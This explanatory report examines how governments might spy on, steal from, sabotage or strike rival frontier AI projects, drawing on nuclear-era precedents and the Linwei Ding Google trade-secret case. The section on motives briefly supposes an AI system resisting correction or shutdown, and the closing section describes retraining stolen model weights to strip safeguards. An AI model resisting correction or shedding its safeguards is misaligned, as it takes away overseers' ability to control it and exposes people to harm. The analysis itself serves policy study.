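# How far governments might go to stop a rival's AI project: espionage, theft, coercion, sabotage and military force

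## Why would a government want to stop another country's AI project?

A frontier AI project is an effort, private or state-run, to build the most capable AI systems of its time. The leading projects are in the United States and China, and both governments regard advanced AI as a source of economic and military power. A government that fears what a foreign project will produce can spy on it, steal its work, cut off its supplies, pay or threaten its staff, sabotage its machines or, in the extreme case, bomb them. Most writing on the subject concerns these two countries, partly because they lead the field and partly because both have nuclear weapons, so a conflict between them over AI could escalate to nuclear war.

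Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and people disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

### The parts of an AI project

Researchers first devise algorithms, which here means the design of a model and the procedure for training it. A training run then applies that procedure to vast amounts of data, using many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model if they have enough chips. The chips are kept in data centres, which need a lot of electricity and cooling.

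Leading AI developers spend far more on computing power than on researchers or data, and few companies can make the chips, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the founder of a data company). Taiwan produces a large share of the advanced chips.

Some parts of an AI project are information, which a thief can copy without the owner losing it or even noticing. A rival can't steal the physical parts over a network, but can withhold or wreck them. Researchers can leave to work for another employer.

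| Part | How a rival could acquire it | How a rival could deny it to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Recruit them | Lure them away, threaten them or stop them from travelling |
| Algorithms | Steal the code, or hire someone who knows it | Delete the code, though the knowledge survives in people's heads |
| Training run | Nothing to take until it yields weights | Corrupt the data or the computation, or cut the run short |
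| Model weights | Copy the files | Alter or delete them |
| Chips | Buy, smuggle or rent them | Refuse to sell them, make them fail, destroy them |
| Data centres | Rent capacity from a distance | Disable the cooling, strike the building |
| Electricity | Of no use to a distant rival | Attack the power plant |

### Two aims and two fears

The columns of the table correspond to two aims, to acquire what the rival has and to deny it to the rival. These aims conflict. A government that relies on a rival's discoveries wants the rival to keep making them, and a spy may lose access to the project if someone traces an act of sabotage to the breach the spy was using.

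A government might steal a rival's AI work because stealing a result can be cheaper than producing it. Stopping the project needs a stronger motive, because the rival may retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues give two. A rival that builds a very powerful system may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and endangers everyone, itself included, if it loses control.

The fear of domination rests on the idea that AI could take over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped progress up only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a lead of a few months could grow into one that nobody else could close. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of dominance. In the milder case, a state gains, for example, a cyberweapon that can wreck another country's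 infrastructure, but its rivals' nuclear weapons still deter it from going too far. In the more serious case, which they call a "strategic monopoly", even nuclear weapons no longer deter the state, and its rivals are at its mercy.

The second fear, which does not require hostile intent, is that a system might pursue goals its makers never intended and resist being corrected or switched off. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that competition makes this more likely because it leaves less time for safety research and rewards whoever skips it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials afraid of falling behind would accept a 10 per cent or higher risk of losing control. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

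A government that fears domination by a rival can reduce that danger by catching up, and theft is one way to do so. For a government that fears an uncontrolled system, theft only adds a second dangerous project, and it may even have reason to help its rival. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains when another loses control of a superintelligence, and note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

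### Would the winner really dominate?

A government may fear that a rival's AI project will let the rival dominate it. The standard term for this kind of power is "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals and so the world. Bostrom argues that whether one project gains such a lead depends a lot on how quickly AI improves. If a system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the first project will probably finish that transition before the second-best project starts it. If the transition takes decades, several projects are likely to go through it at the same time, with none far ahead.

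In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give two conditions for AI to bring a decisive military advantage. The leap in military capability must be very fast, or other states would match it or interfere before it was complete. The new system must also undermine nuclear deterrence, the ability of a nuclear power to threaten credible retaliation. They do not claim that either condition will hold. They argue that anyone who wants the United States to race for superintelligence because it would bring such an advantage must expect China to believe this too, and to see the American project as a threat to its survival. A rival would then leave the project alone only if it failed to grasp the stakes, did not know of the project, or thought it could still win.

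The political scientist James Fearon disputes the second condition in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a volume from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Fearon uses "AGI" to include superintelligence. In his view, a state once had to defeat its enemy's army before it could devastate the population, but a nuclear state can do so without defeating the army first. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. By this reasoning, neither the United States nor China could safely invade the other, however rich AI made either country.

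Fearon argues that AI could undo this only by making one of two things possible. One is a first strike that destroys every weapon the defender could fire back. The attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stocks at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, nobody could rehearse them under real conditions, and the defender could keep adding decoys. A cyberattack on the defender's communications might silence its forces for a while, but it would leave the weapons intact, and the defender could make the attack harder by isolating those systems more strictly from outside networks. Some limits apply to any intelligence. If a general chooses between lines of attack by tossing a coin in private, no machine can predict the choice, because it can't get the information it would need.

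The other possibility is a near-perfect defence, which Fearon thinks faces even greater obstacles. Missiles can change course at random in flight. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near its ports.

His argument has gaps, most of which he acknowledges. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, though he doubts that nuclear security would be anyone's main worry by then. He accepts that AI might improve the odds of a first strike against today's nuclear forces, and that the rush to restore them would bring its own dangers. The argument also gives states without nuclear weapons no reason to feel safe, and even a nuclear power might lose territory that it did not care about enough to risk nuclear war.

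Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be probable even if it is hard to imagine. They suggest that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon partly answers this by arguing that if writers may credit AI with any power the laws of physics permit, the only policy that makes sense is to destroy all such work everywhere, at once and by force. His case seems stronger for systems that anyone can describe today, but it cannot settle what happens with systems that are still beyond description.

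Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a decision to attack may depend more on what leaders believe than on whether they are right. Even if a disarming strike is technically infeasible, a government that fears its rival will soon be able to carry one out could still attack first.

### What Washington and Beijing appear to believe

The boldest official American statement came in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* asked lawmakers to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI and acquire it. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for American defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The commission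 defined AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which most writers call superintelligence. The text of the recommendation does not name a rival Chinese programme.

The proposal was advisory. It came from a commission that Congress set up in 2000 to make yearly recommendations on relations with China, and which has a reputation for hawkish ideas, as ThePrint noted when reporting on the proposal. But all 12 members voted for the report, which listed the AGI programme first among its 32 recommendations.

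A year later the commission's priorities had shifted. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. It still expected a great deal from technological leadership, writing that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025). By March 2026 a working paper from the commission, *Two Loops* (2026), described a Chinese strategy that has little to do with racing to build superintelligence. China releases open models, which anyone may download and run, and uses them across its factories, where they generate industrial data that competitors lack. The paper warns that chip controls might fail to stop this because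 such models need less computing power.

American officials do not seem to have a settled view of China as a rival in AI. In August 2026, U.S. Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner proposed the *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), which would give the government 180 days to report on China's strength in AI. President Trump has been less tentative. Rendall and colleagues quote him as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States leads China and will continue to do so. Yet they also observe that his government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for instance by letting the chipmaker Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Allowing a rival to buy chips that help it compete suggests that the government is not convinced the next few years will decide who rules the world.

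Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to get there first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that people and companies tied to the United States have built up the story of such a race almost entirely by themselves.

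That judgement deserves some caution. Rendall and colleagues support it with English-language commentary and journalism, cite no Chinese government documents for it, and limit the claim to what China does and says in public. A secret programme might look much the same from outside. According to the headline of an October 2025 news report they list, China is starting to talk about superintelligence. They also warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point about a call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

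Governments that aren't convinced superintelligence is near and would be decisive have little reason to risk an open attack. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss the prospect as science fiction for now, which lowers the danger of a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from growing stronger later. A government needs far less conviction to take milder measures, since ordinary commercial and military rivalry can lead it to spy on a foreign AI company or refuse to sell it chips.

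### From espionage to war

Hendrycks and colleagues rank hostile measures on an escalation ladder, as part of their case that rivals' power to disable a project will deter states from a bid for AI dominance. The mildest measure is espionage against a developer's messages, devices and offices. Next is covert sabotage, which is meant to look like an accident or go unnoticed, such as tampering that spoils a training run or makes chips fail more often. They put the theft of model weights at the same level. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants come third, followed by kinetic attacks, which use physical force such as missiles. The gravest is wider war, with strikes on many data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI. The ladder leaves out bribery, threats against individuals and economic pressure, although Hendrycks and colleagues mention "extorted insiders" among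 the possible saboteurs. Bribery and threats belong near the bottom, because spies and saboteurs often need someone on the inside. Economic pressure is harder to place, because it is open, it kills nobody, and the United States already applies it by limiting chip exports. In its 2026 report, the commission credits those limits as the main reason China still has much less computing power, according to the UA.News article *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*.

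## What have states done in the past to copy or stop a rival's strategic technology?

Governments have used most of the measures covered in this report against each other's nuclear weapons programmes. They have stolen designs, sunk cargoes, killed scientists, tampered with machinery and bombed buildings. These programmes resemble a frontier AI project in that states expected them to shift the balance of power. The first attack on a nuclear plant was more than 80 years ago, long enough to judge what such measures achieve.

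A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. Enrichment plants concentrate the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Producing either material takes large plants and years of work, whereas a fairly small team can design the bomb. Spies have mostly sought designs, while saboteurs and bombers have attacked the plants.

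### Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project

During the Second World War the Soviet Union had several spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The most valuable was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory. In 1945 he gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States later dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, weeks after the CIA had named mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

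The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, which puts the gain at two or three years. The stolen design spared Soviet physicists some false starts, but a uranium shortage still delayed their first reactors. In 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design, which shows they could do the work themselves. Stolen model weights are closer to a finished bomb than to a blueprint, though the thief still needs chips to run them.

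The United States could do little by the time it understood what it had lost. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, and a British court sent him to prison.

### Heavy water in Norway

Germany's wartime physicists planned to build a reactor that used heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. Their only source was the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway. British commandos tried to reach the plant in 1942 and failed. In February 1943, Norwegian saboteurs trained in Britain blew up the equipment that concentrated the heavy water, without killing anyone, but the plant was running again within months. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it that November and set production back by a few months, according to Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. When the Germans tried to ship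 the remaining heavy water home in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing Norwegian passengers and German soldiers.

The Allies needed repeated operations over more than a year, even though they had only one plant to attack. The attacks probably gained them little time, because Germany had decided in 1942 against an all-out effort to build a bomb, and its physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The Allies didn't know this and acted out of fear that the German programme was a serious threat.

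### China, 1963–1964

President Kennedy dreaded a Chinese bomb and seriously considered using force to prevent one. Fuhrmann lists two of the options as a strike with tactical nuclear weapons and a plan to send Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action or at least Soviet consent to an American attack, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

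Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, was less alarmed. State Department analysts argued that a few Chinese bombs would hardly alter the balance of power, since China could not use them without inviting its own destruction. In September 1964 Johnson and his senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than attack it unprovoked. The test, a month later, used enriched uranium. American analysts had expected plutonium, so the United States had misunderstood an important part of the programme it had considered attacking.

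The change of president from Kennedy to Johnson may have influenced the American decision not to attack China's nuclear programme as much as anything China did. In *All Options on the Table*, Rachel Whitlark uses case studies of American presidents and Israeli prime ministers to argue that leaders' beliefs help to explain preventive attacks on nuclear programmes. The United States then tolerated China's nuclear weapons, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

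### Osirak and al-Kibar

Iraq bought its Osirak research reactor from France under terms that let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspect it. Iranian jets hit the reactor in September 1980, at the start of the Iran–Iraq War, but did little damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, before it had started up. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that Israel would have been lost.

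The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded instead that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Her 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for experience it could use later if it acquired a more suitable reactor, free of inspections, and did not intend to make plutonium for bombs there. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam increased both the number of scientists and the funding at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre tenfold after the raid. Braut-Hegghammer thinks that Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons by 1991, when the Gulf War interrupted the work.

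People who defend the raid can use some of the same evidence. Braut-Hegghammer herself accepts that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, and Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Iraq also lost its main supplier, since France refused to help the programme after the raid, as Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) note in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*. Sceptics reply that France would probably have cut off the fuel anyway if Iraq had tried to make plutonium illegally.

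The dispute is about what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. He was at war with Iran and might have decided to build a bomb anyway, in which case the raid slowed him down. If he had no such plan in 1981, the raid helped create the danger Israel wanted to remove. The evidence that the secret effort grew is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how many years the raid gained.

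Israel's strike on Syria in September 2007 had a simpler outcome. Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help before it could operate. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. In his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, Bush wrote that the mission would be easy but that attacking without warning or justification "would create severe blowback". Little blowback followed Israel's strike. Few leaders criticised Israel, and Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Israel did not publicly admit the strike until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's government not to retaliate. As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt the reactor, but the civil war that began in 2011 makes it impossible to tell how long the strike alone would have delayed Syria's nuclear efforts.

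### Stuxnet and the killing of scientists

Stuxnet was a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Reporters and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. It took over the computers that controlled the centrifuges, changed the machines' speed for short periods, and then left them alone for weeks. Meanwhile, it showed the operators readings it had recorded during normal operation. Iran's centrifuges were an old, fragile design that broke often, so its engineers had good reason to suspect bad parts or their own mistakes. The program did no damage on computers that did not control that kind of equipment, so other people had little reason to look for it. A security company in Belarus found it in 2010, after it had spread far beyond Natanz.

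The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges then at Natanz. Estimates of how long this delayed Iran vary widely. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that Stuxnet had no lasting effect and may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its plant. Iran replaced the broken machines within months and went on producing more enriched uranium, which favours the lower estimates, though it might have expanded production faster without Stuxnet.

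Attackers also killed four scientists with links to the Iranian programme between 2010 and 2012. In November 2020 they killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the former head of its weapons work. Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility. In June 2025 Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists and acknowledged doing so.

Researchers at Georgia Tech found that since the Second World War, at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction, targeting nine national nuclear programmes. The political scientist Doreen Horschig examined a separate set of preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 in *Replication Data for Turning a Blind Eye*, and found that assassination was the most common method, ahead of air strikes, sabotage and cyberattacks.

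Nobody has a reliable figure for how much time the killings gained. When a specialist dies, colleagues who know the same physics may lack the same practical skill. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, however, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 per cent, and after an explosion at Natanz in April 2021 Iran announced that it would go to 60 per cent. Bombs usually need uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and most of the work of reaching that level comes in the earlier stages. Iran was also responding to the United States' withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement and its restored sanctions.

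### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States joined. The two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running. The best public figures for how far this set Iran back come from *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times that relies on anonymous sources. Before the campaign, American intelligence agencies thought that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, a delay of roughly six months.

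These figures are for how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to, but Iran denies wanting one. The agencies and the IAEA say it stopped work on a warhead in 2003, though Israel and some experts argue it secretly kept parts of that programme.

The second campaign began on 28 February 2026. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that a round of talks had ended without a deal two days earlier. Two months into the war, the American estimate had not changed. The United States had aimed mainly at Iran's conventional forces, leaders and arms industry, although Israel hit several nuclear sites. There were also fewer nuclear targets left to bomb. The most important was about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA believes about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan.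 Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Reuters that the material was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

The White House says the first campaign "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. That may be close to true of the enrichment plants, but Iran still has its uranium. Even so, the intelligence estimates might understate the damage. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that American strikes on Iran's air defences have reduced the threat, because Iran is now less able to defend its nuclear sites if it rushes to build a bomb. The former inspector David Albright says the deaths of Iran's scientists make it less certain that a bomb would work.

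Outsiders also know less about the programme than they did before the attacks. The IAEA had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). It also told its members that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). The United States is now offering $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear sites, equipment and scientists.

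Iran has sealed tunnel entrances at Isfahan and sped up construction deep underground near Natanz, according to an Israeli research centre cited in Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program*. Israel believes Iran moved some of its uranium and advanced centrifuges to a site there called Pickaxe Mountain (Yeung 2026, *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility*). In late November 2026, President Trump said the United States had seen no "real activity" at the site but would hit it if strikes resumed (Rai 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*).

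The war led Iran to choke off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and to strike targets in the Gulf, including data centres. The war and the death of the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, have also strengthened Iranians who openly call for a nuclear bomb. In July 2026 American intelligence analysts judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

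| Target | Method | Estimated effect on the target's timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1940s | Espionage | Soviet bomb two or three years sooner |
| Germany, 1942–1944 | Raids, bombing, sinking a ferry | Months of heavy-water production lost, with no bomb in prospect |
| China, 1963–1964 | None, after the United States considered force | None |
| Iraq, 1981 | Air strike | Disputed: a slower route, but a larger secret effort |
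| Syria, 2007 | Air strike | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Iran, about 2009–2010 | Stuxnet | Between almost nothing and two years |
| Iran, 2010–2020 | Killing scientists | No reliable estimate |
| Iran, June 2025 | Air and missile strikes, killing scientists | Roughly six months' delay |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Air and missile strikes | No further delay, on the American estimate of May 2026 |

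### When do states attack, and does it work?

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) gathered every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear sites of a country without nuclear weapons. A state was more likely to do so if it had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies diverged. Other researchers later reran the original data and code and reproduced the result for earlier fighting, but they did not test whether it holds under different assumptions.

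Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to hold states back. But in his own history of the cases, Fuhrmann writes that the United States spared Chinese and North Korean sites partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe, and that India spared a Pakistani plant partly because it feared condemnation. Such concerns may do little to stop a frightened government from considering an attack but still affect whether it orders one. There have been too few actual attacks to settle the question statistically.

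In January 2012 the two scholars applied their findings to Iran. They thought an attack was less likely than the press implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a direct war with Iran. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones and had the expertise to rebuild. Their forecast about the likelihood of an attack held for 13 years, and Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024, before it failed. Their doubt that an attack would work has held up well so far.

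Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied how well 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 worked. Peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime strikes were less effective because attackers missed or didn't know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the United States didn't bomb some Iraqi facilities because it didn't know about them. However, the peacetime finding is based on only two attacks, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria, and historians dispute the effect of the first.

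Attacks caused the longest delays when the target was still far from building a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify legally. In a policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer makes a compatible argument about how the target responds. A country that has barely begun may find it too expensive to start again, especially if foreign suppliers withdraw. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, its officials have careers invested in the programme, and the attack gives it another reason to want a deterrent. She warned in 2011 that attacking Iran, which was already close to this stage, could hasten an Iranian bomb.

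An article for the Washington Institute, an American think tank, argues for preventive action against Iran. It says sceptics focus too much on how many buildings the bombs would destroy and too little on the risks of the alternative, living with a nuclear-armed Iran and relying on deterrence. It counts prevention as a success if it leads Iran to decide to halt activities that could give it a bomb, such as enrichment. The comparison with deterrence is fair, since a six-month delay may be worth having if Iran would otherwise have a bomb next year. But by the article's own measure, the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 have not yet succeeded. The IAEA can't establish whether enrichment has stopped, and Iran's security chief said in November that not "a single particle" of enriched material would leave the country.

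### What made an attack thinkable

Israel could stop the work at Osirak in Iraq or al-Kibar in Syria by destroying one building. Neither country could readily replace what it had lost, because each depended on a foreign supplier. *Preventing Proliferation Consequences and Alternatives to Using Military Force*, a set of slides by the Belfer Center, lists a short target list, confidence in intelligence and limited political aims among the things that help a strike succeed. Israel had all three when it struck Osirak in 1981 and al-Kibar in 2007. In 2026, the attackers of Iran faced a long list of targets and a missing stockpile, and they had much larger aims.

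Iraq and Syria also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but even the threat of weaker retaliation has made leaders hesitate. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear sites, and its defence secretary, William Perry, later said officials were "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul. A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. In the 1980s India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Pakistan in turn considered striking Indian sites. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities.

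Leaders may also hold back from a strike because the hostile government might fall, or other powers might persuade it to give up its programme, as happened with Libya. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, lists these possibilities among the considerations to weigh before a strike, alongside sanctions and all-out war.

States have occasionally considered attacking a rival that already had nuclear weapons. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites during the border crisis of 1969, five years after China's first test. Neither country attacked. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear complex during the 1991 Gulf War, but missed. The successful raids on Iraq and Syria are a poor guide to what the United States or China would risk against the other, because each has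 a much larger nuclear force than the Soviet Union faced in 1969.

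## What has been stolen from AI developers, and how much does it help the thief?

A government or company can get a foreign developer's work through an employee, by breaking into the developer's computers, or by distillation, which means questioning the developer's models and training its own on the answers. In 2026 the White House, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) accused Chinese companies of distillation. The evidence of theft by employees is firmer, because the main case went to trial.

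### The engineer who copied Google's designs

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. According to the original indictment, he pasted the contents of Google files into the notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them, which kept Google from immediately detecting the copying.

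The papers explained how Google builds and runs the supercomputers it uses to train AI, including its own AI chips, its systems based on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The trade secrets did not include model weights, so Ding had no finished model to run. But the engineering knowledge he had might have saved another company some expensive mistakes.

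He hoped to build a business on it. Around June 2022 he was discussing the post of chief technology officer with a young Chinese company called Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. That November he circulated a company document that included the line "We just need to replicate and upgrade it", quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that he didn't tell Google about either company, and that while he was in China he had an intern use his identity badge to make it seem he was at the office.

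Google questioned him in December 2023 about a later upload he made from China. The indictment alleges that he signed a statement saying he had deleted what he took. He then downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned. Google realized what he was doing only when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

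Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and later extended the charges to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years per count, compared with 10 for trade-secret theft, and requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that his lawyers argued the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that being a bad employee is not a crime. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts, which the Justice Department called the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

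On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out Ding's espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand. The espionage case failed in large part because of timing. Prosecutors relied on Ding's hopes of working with two state-controlled bodies and on his application to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China catch up in computing infrastructure. But he applied in late 2023, months after he had copied most of the files. By then, Chhabria wrote in the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Nothing at the trial indicated that any of his colleagues in China were affiliated with that government.

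Ding's espionage convictions were overturned because prosecutors did not prove that he had the required knowledge and intent when he took the files. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributes the outcome to their failure to prove that he was working for China, but the law does not require that. Chhabria had ruled earlier in the case that a theft can be economic espionage even if no foreign government sponsored or coordinated it, according to Courthouse News. He had also said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

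On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months too lenient for what he called a systematic and brazen theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal on the espionage counts.

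On 19 October, without waiting for the appeal, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up investor MiraclePlus and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus, under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its first funding in return for a stake. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reported that MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan.

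Ding probably gained little. He was still looking for investors in November 2023, and prosecutors charged him less than three months after he left Google. A company with money, engineers and a supply of chips could have made much better use of the same files. The case is therefore good evidence of how easily an insider can take designs from a company as rich as Google, but it shows little about how much such designs would help a rival.

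### What a thief gets with a model's weights

Someone who copies a leading model's weights saves the cost of a training run. They can also use the model without the developer seeing what they ask, search it for weaknesses that the original shares, and retrain it to drop its safeguards. This retraining takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that went into making the model.

The number of chips a thief needs depends on how it will use the stolen model. A company serving millions of customers would need large data centres, whereas an intelligence agency running a few hundred copies to find software flaws could manage with far fewer chips. The thief also can't learn from the weights how to make the next model, which depends on the developer's training data, its code and its staff's memory of what failed. Developers now replace their best models every few months, so a thief that can't develop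 its own has to keep stealing new ones to keep up.

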